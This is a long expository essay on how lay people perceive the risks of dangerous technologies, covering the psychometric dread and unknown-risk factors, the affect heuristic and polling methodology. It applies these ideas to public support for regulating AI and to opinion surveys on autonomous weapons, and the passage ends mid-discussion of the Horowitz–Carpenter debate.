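# Lay Risk Intuitions about Dangerous Technologies and Support for AI Regulation

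## What lay risk intuitions are and how they are measured

A lay risk intuition is a non-specialist's quick judgement, made without calculating anything, that something is dangerous. Much of the public argument over artificial intelligence (AI) rests on the intuition that a machine that can kill or outwit people is dangerous to build. People can reach this judgement without knowing how a guided missile or a neural network works. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, drew his from a film. "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

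Many people share some version of this unease. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, an American polling centre, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States, and 64% said it is too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It is less clear how many of them were worried about killer robots. Theusch worries mainly that self-driving trucks will take his job, and someone with only that worry could also answer "too fast".

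### Hazard, risk and perceived risk

A hazard is anything that can do harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A bottle of poison is the same hazard in a locked cabinet as on a kitchen table, but the risk is much greater on the table. Perceived risk is how risky people say something is, and researchers measure it with survey ratings. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who helped found this line of research, argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that health and safety regulators need to understand how people think about risk, because well-meant policies may otherwise fail.

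Lay and expert ratings often differ. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* gives an example. In a 1987 study, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses) and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In Roper polls from about the same time, the public ranked chemical waste disposal and water pollution highest, and indoor air pollution much lower.

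Some of the gap between expert and lay judgments probably comes from ignorance, since radon has no smell and makes few headlines. But lay people also consider things that a death rate leaves out, such as whether the harm could strike thousands at once, whether it reaches future generations, and how much dread it inspires. They may also judge a risk by one overall good or bad feeling about its source, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic. So when an expert and a lay person disagree about "risk", they are sometimes answering different questions. AI poses a further problem because there are no statistics on systems outwitting their developers comparable to the lung cancer statistics that radon experts can consult.

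### Acting before the harm or after it

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has proven that it does harm. Drug approval is the most familiar example. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine until its trials have shown, to the Food and Drug Administration's satisfaction, that the drug is safe and works. A moratorium goes further and halts the activity altogether, usually until a condition is met. California has had a moratorium on new nuclear power plants since 1976, pending a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently.

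Under liability, by contrast, a company can sell a ladder without asking permission. If a rung snaps, the injured customer can sue, but has to show that the ladder was defective and caused the injury. The threat of a lawsuit prevents some harm by giving the company a reason to build good ladders. Liability works badly when the harm is permanent, too large for the company to pay for, or impossible to trace to a culprit. Precaution also has a drawback, since patients who could benefit from a good drug have to go without it until the review is finished.

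The lay intuition "don't build that" leans towards precaution because it applies before anything has gone wrong. Pollsters already ask the public about two kinds of precaution for AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included one question about independent safety standards for AI companies and another that offered the option of stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. However, a person can think AI is dangerous and still prefer to deal with harm through lawsuits after it occurs.

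### From a feeling to a law

For the intuition to do any good, several things have to happen. People have to feel that some technology is dangerous. They have to carry that feeling over to AI. They have to turn it into a preference for some policy, lawmakers have to turn the preference into law, and the law has to reduce the danger. Each of these can fail while the others hold:

- A person may find an armed drone horrifying and feel nothing of the kind about the chatbot that helps with the children's homework.
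- Someone who is afraid of AI may want no new rules, because he distrusts the government that would write them or expects a rival country to go ahead anyway.
- Voters may favour a rule whenever a pollster asks and never think of it at an election, in which case the issue has low salience, and lawmakers can safely ignore it.
- A legislature may pass a law that covers the wrong systems, or one so costly that it keeps out safer products along with dangerous ones.

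The later links can also hold without the earlier ones. Many people may want AI regulated to protect jobs or privacy without fearing the machines at all, and legislatures sometimes act on expert advice while the public pays no attention. So evidence for one link is weak evidence for the next. A poll can show that most people are afraid without showing that most want a ban, and even a poll showing that most want a ban is little evidence that they will get one. Theusch moved directly from talking about the robots to expressing resignation, saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

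### Who answers a poll

Pollsters ask a sample of people a question and report what share gave each answer. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. AP-NORC draws its respondents from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by probability sampling. An opt-in panel, by contrast, consists of people who volunteered online.

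Opt-in panels are cheap, and much of the research on public opinion about AI relies on online samples of volunteers. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined the sampling methods of 112 studies from a database of AI opinion research covering 2014 to 2023. Only 18% used probability samples, while 39% tried to match an online sample to the population with quotas or weights, and 43% recruited online without any adjustment.

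Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared survey answers from three probability-based panels and three opt-in panels with 28 benchmarks, such as government statistics. In all, 29,937 adults answered the same questionnaire in the summer of 2021. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. These figures are approximate, since another set of benchmarks could have given a different ratio, and Pew runs one of the probability-based panels itself. An error of six points can reverse the result when answers are split 52 to 48, but it hardly matters when 80% of people give the same answer.

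The average also hides a worse problem: some people answer insincerely. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* recounts how an opt-in poll seemed to show a substantial share of young Americans denying the Holocaust. When Pew asked young people in its probability panel, very few denied it. Insincere answers most distort estimates of rare and startling opinions. Suppose that 1% of people hold some belief and that 5% of respondents click yes or no at random. The poll will then show about 3.5% holding it, more than three times the true share. AI-powered bots can also open false accounts in online panels and take hundreds of surveys a day, according to SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*. SSRS is a survey firm that sells access to a probability panel, so it has an interest in the matter.

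### The margin of error

Even a perfect probability sample will miss the true figure a little, by luck of the draw. The margin of error describes how large that miss is likely to be. The standard formula, which ABC News gives in its polling standards, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

Here n is the number of respondents. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5 and represents an evenly divided public, for which sampling error is largest. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For 1,000 respondents, 0.25 / 1,000 is 0.00025, the square root of that is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times 0.0158 is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If half of the sample favours a rule, the true share probably lies between 47% and 53%. If the pollster drew a hundred such samples, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share.

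Adding respondents shrinks the margin of error slowly, and a poll of 2,000 people still has a margin of 2.2 points. The margin is much larger for subgroups. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 people, so estimates of what young Republicans think, for example, are often very imprecise. A comparison of two polls includes the sampling error of both. If support goes from 50% to 53% between two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points, so the rise may be due to chance.

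The formula also assumes a simple random sample, which pollsters almost never have. They count some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other traits, and this weighting reduces precision. For AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, while Labow reports 2.9. The poll was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140, which is still precise enough to distinguish 64% from an even split.

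AAPOR warns that the margin of error has no meaning for opt-in polls, because it depends on known chances of selection. It also warns that the margin covers only random sampling error, so a badly worded question put to a perfect sample can have a small margin of error and a useless result.

### What the question does to the answer

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* shows how much wording can change survey answers. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. This matters for surveys about AI because most people will support a safety rule when the question doesn't mention its downsides.

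The best way to measure how wording affects answers is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts or questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce shows the effect of the wording. YouGov, a polling company, ran such an experiment in Britain on leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. In one group, 38% agreed with a statement that the country should leave so that it could better control who comes in, while in another group, which got a neutral question, 20% wanted to leave. YouGov chose the topic because few people have a strong view on it, which is probably also true of the details of AI law.

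Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It inflates agreement on any question that asks people whether they agree, and Pew notes that it is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents. YouGov also tested this with a question about Ukraine. When respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the government was not doing enough to help, 24% agreed. When the question instead offered a choice between too little, too much and about the right amount, 17% chose "too little". Acquiescence may not explain the whole seven-point difference, because the second version also offered a middle answer.

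Hill and Roberts (2023) used a cleaner design, randomly giving people either a yes-or-no question or its opposite, so that a habit of saying yes would push the two results in opposite directions. According to the summary in *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, the habit could raise the apparent number of believers by 50% or more for some conspiracy beliefs. This is a reason to somewhat discount claims that most people "agree that AI should be regulated". The AP-NORC result needs less of a discount for this habit, since its respondents chose between "too fast", "too slow" and "about right".

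Lists have a similar effect. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy as the issue that mattered most when the pollster offered it among five options, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. Someone who picks AI from a list of worries may not have been thinking about it before seeing the list.

Two polls from the autumn of 2026 show how reported concern about AI depends on the question and on how answers are grouped. Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A few weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The gap reflects this difference in measurement, not a collapse in concern between the polls. Quinnipiac asked about a possible threat, and its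 73% combines the 38% who were "very" concerned with the 35% who were "somewhat" concerned. The "very concerned" group alone comes close to the ABC figure. A writer could therefore make the public seem frightened or calm by choosing which figure to cite, without misquoting either poll.

### Correlation and cause

If a poll finds that the people who rate AI as most dangerous are also the most supportive of regulating it, fear may be causing the support, but party could also explain both. Democrats in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Republicans to call AI development too fast, and Democrats also tend to favour regulating business in general. It is also possible that people who already want technology companies reined in call their products dangerous to support their case. Comparing people of the same party, age and education helps, but no questionnaire measures every factor that could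 matter.

Survey experiments avoid this problem, including conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a policy at once. If researchers show a warning about AI to a random half of respondents and that half supports regulation more than the other, the warning caused the difference. Opt-in samples are also less of a problem here, because a panel with too many young or very online people has them in both halves. Respondents who click at random mostly make the difference harder to detect, since the warning doesn't affect their answers.

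Experiments usually measure an answer given minutes after a participant reads a paragraph. They may not show whether the effect lasts a week, survives a counterargument, or leads anyone to write to a senator. Dreksler and colleagues distinguish what people think about AI from what they feel and what they do. In the 189 public opinion studies in their database, 88% of the questions were about what people think, 7% were about behaviour, and only 4% were about emotions, which limits how much the studies can show about intuitions.

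## How a technology comes to feel dangerous

Some technologies frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest, and others far less. Psychologists have studied this mismatch since the 1970s, mainly with a method called the psychometric paradigm. They ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for a few dimensions that explain the ratings. Researchers have since applied the method to AI.

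The method came out of an argument about how much risk society should accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer this with economic data. He assumed that society had reached roughly the right balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so past figures would show what people find acceptable. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) reports his conclusion that the public will accept about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity such as skiing than from an involuntary hazard such as food preservatives, if both bring the same benefit. But people may put up with a risk only because they have no say in it. *How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) instead asked people directly how much risk they found acceptable.

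### From a list of hazards to a map

In *How safe is safe enough*, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest item. Others scored the benefits in the same way. Everyone then said whether each item's present level of risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

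The participants then rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with closely matching questions, and *What makes risk acceptable* (2016) gives their wording. Some ask whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether a person can avoid harm through skill or care, whether the risk is new, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once. Another asks whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".

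The next step is to average each rating over all the participants, which gives every hazard a profile of nine numbers. These are three of the profiles from 2013:

| Quality, and what a 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Bicycles | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness (involuntary) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 1.82 | 2.85 |
| Immediacy (delayed) | 4.39 | 5.74 | 3.14 | 3.59 |
| Knowledge among those exposed (not known) | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.99 |
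| Scientific knowledge (not known) | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.29 | 2.40 |
| Control (controllable) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 5.42 | 4.32 |
| Newness (old) | 3.73 | 4.90 | 6.42 | 5.33 |
| Catastrophe (kills many at once) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 2.33 | 3.19 |
| Dread (dreaded) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 1.61 | 2.84 |
| Severity (certain to be fatal) | 5.71 | 3.19 | 3.42 | 4.16 |

The nine scales overlap a good deal. In the 2013 data, the average ratings of dread and severity had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Involuntary risks also tended to be uncontrollable ones. Factor analysis is a way of replacing overlapping scales like these with a few combined scores. Each combined score is a weighted sum:

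score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Each z is how many standard deviations a hazard's average rating on one scale is above or below the mean for all the hazards. Nuclear power's z for dread is (5.28 − 2.84) / 0.92, or about 2.7, where 2.84 is the mean of the 30 dread ratings and 0.92 is their standard deviation. The analyst chooses the weights that spread the hazards' scores out as widely as possible, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. They then choose a second set of weights to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finally, they rotate the two axes so that each of the nine scales counts heavily towards one score and little towards the other, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

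The researchers found two factors, which they called dread risk and unknown risk. In the 1978 study, dread risk covered harm that is catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and unknown risk covered harm that is new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. In later studies, lack of control became part of the dread factor, and in 2013 involuntariness also contributed more strongly to it. The labels are the researchers' own summaries of which scales correlated, so the boundary between the factors is somewhat imprecise.

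The two scores place each hazard on a map, with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. The best-known version, in Slovic's *Perception of risk*, places 81 hazards using 18 qualities. In examples from Slovic and colleagues, nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology are both dreaded and unknown, while nerve gas, dams and commercial aviation are dreaded but familiar. Microwave ovens and water chlorination are unfamiliar but little dreaded, and bicycles and power mowers are familiar and little dreaded. Some studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

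### Why nuclear power came first and twentieth

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) compared League members with college students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional group) and experts. All four groups rated nuclear power in much the same way, at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. They saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also involve radiation, but the groups rated them as more voluntary, more familiar and far less catastrophic.

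When the same people ranked the 30 items by overall risk, League members and students put nuclear power first, and the Active Club put it eighth. The experts put it 20th, according to Slovic's 1987 paper, and ranked X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did.

Since the groups gave nuclear power such similar profiles, they seem to have disagreed mainly about what makes something risky. *Rating the Risks* tested this with 25 hazards for which technical estimates of annual deaths were available. The experts' risk scores followed those estimates so closely that the experts apparently treated risk as another word for annual deaths. Lay people's scores followed the estimates only moderately. Ignorance of death tolls doesn't fully explain this weaker match, since lay people, when asked, give estimates of annual deaths somewhat like the technical ones. For the League members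 and students, a combination of dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted risk scores almost perfectly.

Estimates for a disastrous year mattered most for nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the coming year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year. These figures are not quite comparable, because prompt deaths exclude later deaths from cancer, which respondents may have counted. Respondents also had to assume a disaster, so a high estimate doesn't mean they thought one was likely. Still, many of them imagined an accident far worse than the one the engineers had modelled.

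### Dread and the wish for strict rules

A hazard's position on the map also predicts what people want done about it. Slovic and colleagues found that dread was the most important factor. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people judged the hazard, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. In ratings from 95 lay people, average perceived risk and average desire for risk reduction correlated at 0.81 across the 30 hazards.

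That strong correlation fits the idea that people support rules for things that feel dangerous. But in data from 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.19 between perceived risk and desired risk reduction in their two groups of participants, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, yet on average people rated that risk as about acceptable. Participants in 2013 were also more content in general. About a quarter of their judgements were that an item should be safer, compared with half in 1978.

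The change may have happened because many of the hazards had become safer, partly through regulation. Someone who thinks the government has already dealt with a danger may want nothing further, even if the danger still frightens them. Answers about handguns may also have split along political lines, which an average would not show. Or the measure may be noisy. On average, the same participants wanted police work to be more than 12 times safer and skiing at least 7 times safer, and one of the two groups thought pesticides could be riskier than they are, which is hard to believe as a considered view. With 75 participants, a few odd answers could have moved the averages considerably. I would not conclude from the study that dread has stopped mattering, but it does show that people can find a technology frightening without demanding new rules.

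### One feeling behind two judgements

People may apply the affect heuristic to a technology's benefits as well as its risks, basing both judgements on one feeling. Actual risks and benefits should tend to rise together, because people usually ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless, but people's ratings of them often move in opposite directions. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship*, found that activities rated high in risk tended to be rated low in benefit, and that the link depended on a person's overall evaluation of the activity. Someone who liked a technology tended to judge it both safe and useful.

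A more deliberate process could produce the same pattern if respondents weighed the good against the bad and reported the net result on both scales. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to separate the two explanations by limiting some respondents' time to deliberate. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had 5.2 seconds per rating, with an on-screen clock and a beep if they ran over. The rest had no time limit.

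For each item, the researchers correlated the risk ratings with the benefit ratings across participants. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07, and for nuclear power they were −0.30 and −0.07. One would expect this if people rely on a general feeling when they have no time to think. The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest, because the difference only approached statistical significance when the researchers instead correlated each person's ratings across the items, leaving out the extreme cases of cigarettes and solar power. The averages were then −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it.

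In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues changed how people felt about technologies by giving 213 University of Oregon students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read about either the risks or the benefits, which the texts described as either high or low. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Among its readers, the average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text made no claim about how useful nuclear power was.

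The affect heuristic is much clearer in averages than in individual answers. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, changes in the judgement that the text addressed correlated at −0.75 with changes in the other judgement. Among individual answers, the text moved the judgement it addressed in the intended direction in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other judgement moved as the theory predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The full predicted pattern therefore appeared in less than a quarter of all cases.

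The tendency seems to be real. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, 2021) repeated the information experiment in two larger studies with a stricter analysis and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit across three technologies. But neither the 1978 study nor the 2013 replication found a systematic relationship between average risk and average benefit, perhaps because different people supplied the two ratings. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted respondents into four types. Only the "polarized" type saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk. Another type readily described some activities as both very useful and very dangerous.

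Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found a related effect when they reanalysed ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities from Slovic's research group. People rated things that gave them pleasure as less risky, even after the analysis accounted for expected deaths and other qualities. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that a risk rating is partly a judgment of whether a thing leaves people better or worse off. The result is equally consistent with deliberate weighing and the affect heuristic. Either way, answers to a poll question about danger alone also partly reflect how useful people think a technology is. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that supporters of a hazardous technology might do better to stress its benefits than to keep insisting that its risks are small.

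### Vivid examples and accidents that serve as warnings

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it misleads people when an event is memorable for some other reason, such as heavy news coverage. In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. Participants tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes.

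Recent news may also have affected the 2013 ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that private aviation and handguns had each moved about two points towards the catastrophic end of the seven-point scale since 1978, and skiing and mountain climbing had moved about one and a half. In the month before the study, an airliner crashed in San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. The press had also covered two deadly avalanches at length. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody asked the participants what they were thinking of.

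An accident can also change people's minds by giving them information. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet stricter regulation and higher construction costs followed. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the public took the accident as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. They had 21 women rate ten imaginary accidents. The more deaths an accident caused, the more suffering the women attributed to it. But how much they worried, and how much effort they wanted put into preventing a repeat, depended on how much the accident revealed about future danger, not on the number of deaths. For example, a bus skidding on ice reveals little that people didn't know, while a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car reveals a danger in every car of that model.

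In a follow-up, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how much of a warning an accident that killed one or two people would be. Their ratings correlated at 0.58 with the hazard's dread score, 0.71 with its unknown score, and 0.92 with the two combined. So a small accident is most alarming when the technology is both dreaded and poorly understood. The samples were small and the accidents were hypothetical, but the theory explains the public reaction to Three Mile Island better than the number of deaths does. It also makes that reaction look more reasonable, because a near miss can be evidence about a system that has not yet failed badly.

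### Values and group loyalty

The explanations so far concern individual psychology. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework that adds society and culture to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had gone further in 1982, arguing that psychometric studies ignore the social processes that largely determine which dangers a society fears and which it overlooks.

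According to the cultural theory of risk, people notice the dangers that threaten or discredit their preferred way of organising society. The theory classifies ways of life by how strongly people are tied to groups and how much rank and rules govern what they do. People who value equality are quick to see danger in industries run by large corporations, because the danger supports a complaint they already have. People who value free enterprise are slower to see it, because admitting it would invite regulation. People who value hierarchy tend to trust official experts and worry more about disorder. A fourth group, the fatalists, think they can do little about any of these dangers.

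The comparison between the League and the Active Club fits this theory fairly well. The business and professional people of the Active Club ranked nuclear power, pesticides and spray cans much lower for risk than the League did, and Fischhoff's team described the League as generally liberal and environmentally minded. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups probably differed in many ways besides their values. The comparison also complicates the theory, because the groups gave the 30 hazards very similar ratings for dread, control and the other qualities. If values mattered, they affected how people judged risk from those qualities more than whether people noticed them.

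Slovic and colleagues replied to their critics that understanding how people think about risk can inform policy even if it can't resolve every question. This modest defence leaves room for both sides. The map can help explain why nuclear power worries more people than bicycles do, while cultural theory can better explain why some people worry about nuclear power and others don't.

### What averaging hides

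The psychometric results look impressive partly because they rest on averages, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between people before the analysis begins. Gregory and Mendelsohn explained 82% of the variation in perceived risk with nine variables, but this was variation between the average ratings of 84 items.

A made-up example shows how much difference averaging can make. Suppose that each person's ratings of risk and of dread both consist of a shared view of the hazard, with a variance of 1 across hazards, plus personal noise with a variance of 3. The noise in one rating is unrelated to the noise in the other. The correlation between single ratings is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25, and dread explains about 6% of the variation in risk. Averaging the ratings of 76 people changes no one's ratings, but it reduces the variance of the noise to 3/76, or about 0.04. The correlation rises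 to 1 / 1.04, or about 0.96, and dread explains more than 90% of the variation.

Slovic and colleagues responded to the criticism by reanalysing their own data. For each of the 30 hazards, they checked whether people who rated it higher on a given quality also judged it riskier. Most of the correlations were low. Dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.20 or above for 13 hazards, and severity did so for 22. The correlation between perceived risk and the wish for risk reduction, which had been 0.81 across hazards, averaged 0.43 across people. They called these results "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

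They also replied that correlations between individuals are weakened by careless answers and by differences in how people use a rating scale. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if dread is the reason they all think it risky. In 1982, a team led by Gardner addressed this by recruiting people likely to disagree, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Among the 367 respondents, the team found many of the same relationships that had appeared in the averages. The theory therefore applies to individuals too, though the relationships are much weaker than the map suggests.

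Participants can also rate only the qualities that researchers put in front of them. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which people judged how similar pairs of hazards were. Participants grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its profile on the usual scales is very different. Johnson and Tversky speculated that a resemblance between nuclear power and nuclear war might fuel much of the debate about reactors, and the nine scales would not detect that resemblance. The scales also leave out trust. Gupta, Fischer and Frewer (2012), in *Socio-psychological determinants of public acceptance of technologies*, reviewed 292 papers on ten controversial technologies and found that trust was the second most studied factor, after perceived risk. This doesn't measure how much trust matters, but it suggests that many researchers thought the original list was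 incomplete.

### Whether dread is an emotion

On most of the scales in the dread factor, respondents rate a hazard's consequences rather than their own fear. A person can calmly report that a reactor accident would kill many people. Even the question about gut reactions is about what "people" dread, so a respondent who feels no dread can still answer it.

For the doctoral thesis *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) tested whether dread is emotional by giving some respondents emotionally worded questions and others neutral versions. The study had 1,838 respondents from 28 countries. The emotional wording had little influence on judgements of how severe the consequences would be, and those judgements dominated the dread factor. It mainly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice. Griffiths concluded that dread is mainly an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion is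 a separate factor connected with control and choice.

If that is right, a high dread score is weak evidence that people are panicking. They may just think that the worst case is very bad. However, emotional wording in a questionnaire is a mild stimulus, so feeling may still lie behind an answer that the wording doesn't change. Gregory and Mendelsohn's results also rule out one simple version of the severity account, in which dread measures the expected death toll. Expecting more deaths in an average year raised people's ratings of perceived risk but had almost no effect on their ratings of dread.

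### What had moved by 2013

The map has held up reasonably well. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited participants through an online labour market and found that the order of the 30 items had changed little since 1978, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Dread and uncertainty were again the two factors, though dread had more influence than before. The 1978 sample came from a civic organisation in Oregon and the later one from across the country, so the agreement is unlikely to be a quirk of who took part. The difference in samples also makes it hard to tell which changes in the results reflect a real change in opinion.

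The largest differences were in familiarity and knowledge. On average, participants in 2013 rated the 30 items as older, more controllable and better known to science. Catastrophe ratings for spray cans and pesticides fell by 1.26 and 0.94 points. Some of this would be expected of any technology that stays in use for 35 years, and it suggests that the "unknown" part of a technology's bad reputation can fade with experience. Nuclear power changed less. Its catastrophe rating fell by about half a point, to 5.97, but participants still rated it the most dreaded, least controllable and newest of the 30 items, more than half a century after the first commercial reactors opened.

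## What people accept and reject in machines that kill

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, describes one that already exists, the Israeli Harpy, as a munition that detects enemy radar and dives into it. Once the Harpy has found a target, the people who launched it can no longer stop it. Weapons like this share several qualities that people dread in nuclear power: they kill, their victims have no choice in the matter, and nobody fully controls them after launch. They are therefore the most direct test of the intuition that a machine able to kill is dangerous to build.

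### First reactions

In 2012, the campaign group Human Rights Watch argued for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Part of its case was the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". To check whether the public objected to these weapons, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, added questions to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in 2013. She published the results on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. She found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40% who opposed them strongly, while 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. On a separate question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

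Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Many who had answered "not sure" leaned against the weapons in their explanations. One wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Supporters' most common reason was that the weapons would protect American troops. Carpenter found the strongest opposition among active-duty troops, but a representative sample of 1,000 contains only a handful of them.

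Opposition was common in other countries too. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports an online survey of 18,795 adults in late 2018. Overall, 61% opposed using such weapons in war, 22% supported it, and 17% were not sure. A majority opposed it in every country except India, Israel, Brazil and Japan. Support was highest in India (50%), and opposition was highest in Turkey (78%). In the United States, 52% were opposed, close to Carpenter's figure.

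Both polls are now old, and the Ipsos figures are best treated as rough. Ipsos used online panels, left out everyone over 64, and ran the poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. It also began its question by mentioning that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which could lead respondents to suspect that something is wrong with them.

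Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, noted that opposition had been 56% in January 2017 and concluded that public sentiment was hardening. But the later survey covered three more countries and used a slightly different question. Opposition in China apparently rose by 24 points in less than two years, which probably reflects who answered or how Ipsos worded the question more than changes in opinion.

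Ipsos also asked opponents to pick their concerns from a list. Two thirds (66%) picked a moral objection, that killing is something no machine should be permitted to do. A lack of accountability concerned 54% of them, technical failures 45%, and illegality 21%. Later experiments suggest rather different motives, and opponents were choosing from a list, so the 66% figure may not mean that most opposition is a matter of moral principle.

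### A bare question or a scenario

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know how much political arguments would weaken this opposition. In a 2016 article, he repeated a version of Carpenter's question with a new sample. Among respondents given no added context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other respondents first read about the circumstances. Some of these texts were about protecting American troops, while others described autonomous weapons as either more effective than the alternatives or not.

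Support for autonomous weapons rose when they seemed more necessary. Horowitz calls the increase significant in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* but gives no figure. He had concluded in the article that it was too early to say that these weapons violate the public conscience, because opinion about them could still change.

Carpenter objected in another post on Duck of Minerva. She argued that researchers can get almost any answer by asking leading questions, so the fairest measure of opinion is what people say unprompted. She also thought the scenarios were one-sided, because Horowitz had told people about possible advantages but not about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians, which were among the worries her own respondents had raised. Her deepest objection was that the experiment measured when people would set their moral views aside for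 practical reasons, rather than measuring conscience. She compared this with polls on torture, in which some Americans accept torture if the question assumes that it works, which does not show that they have no moral objection to it.

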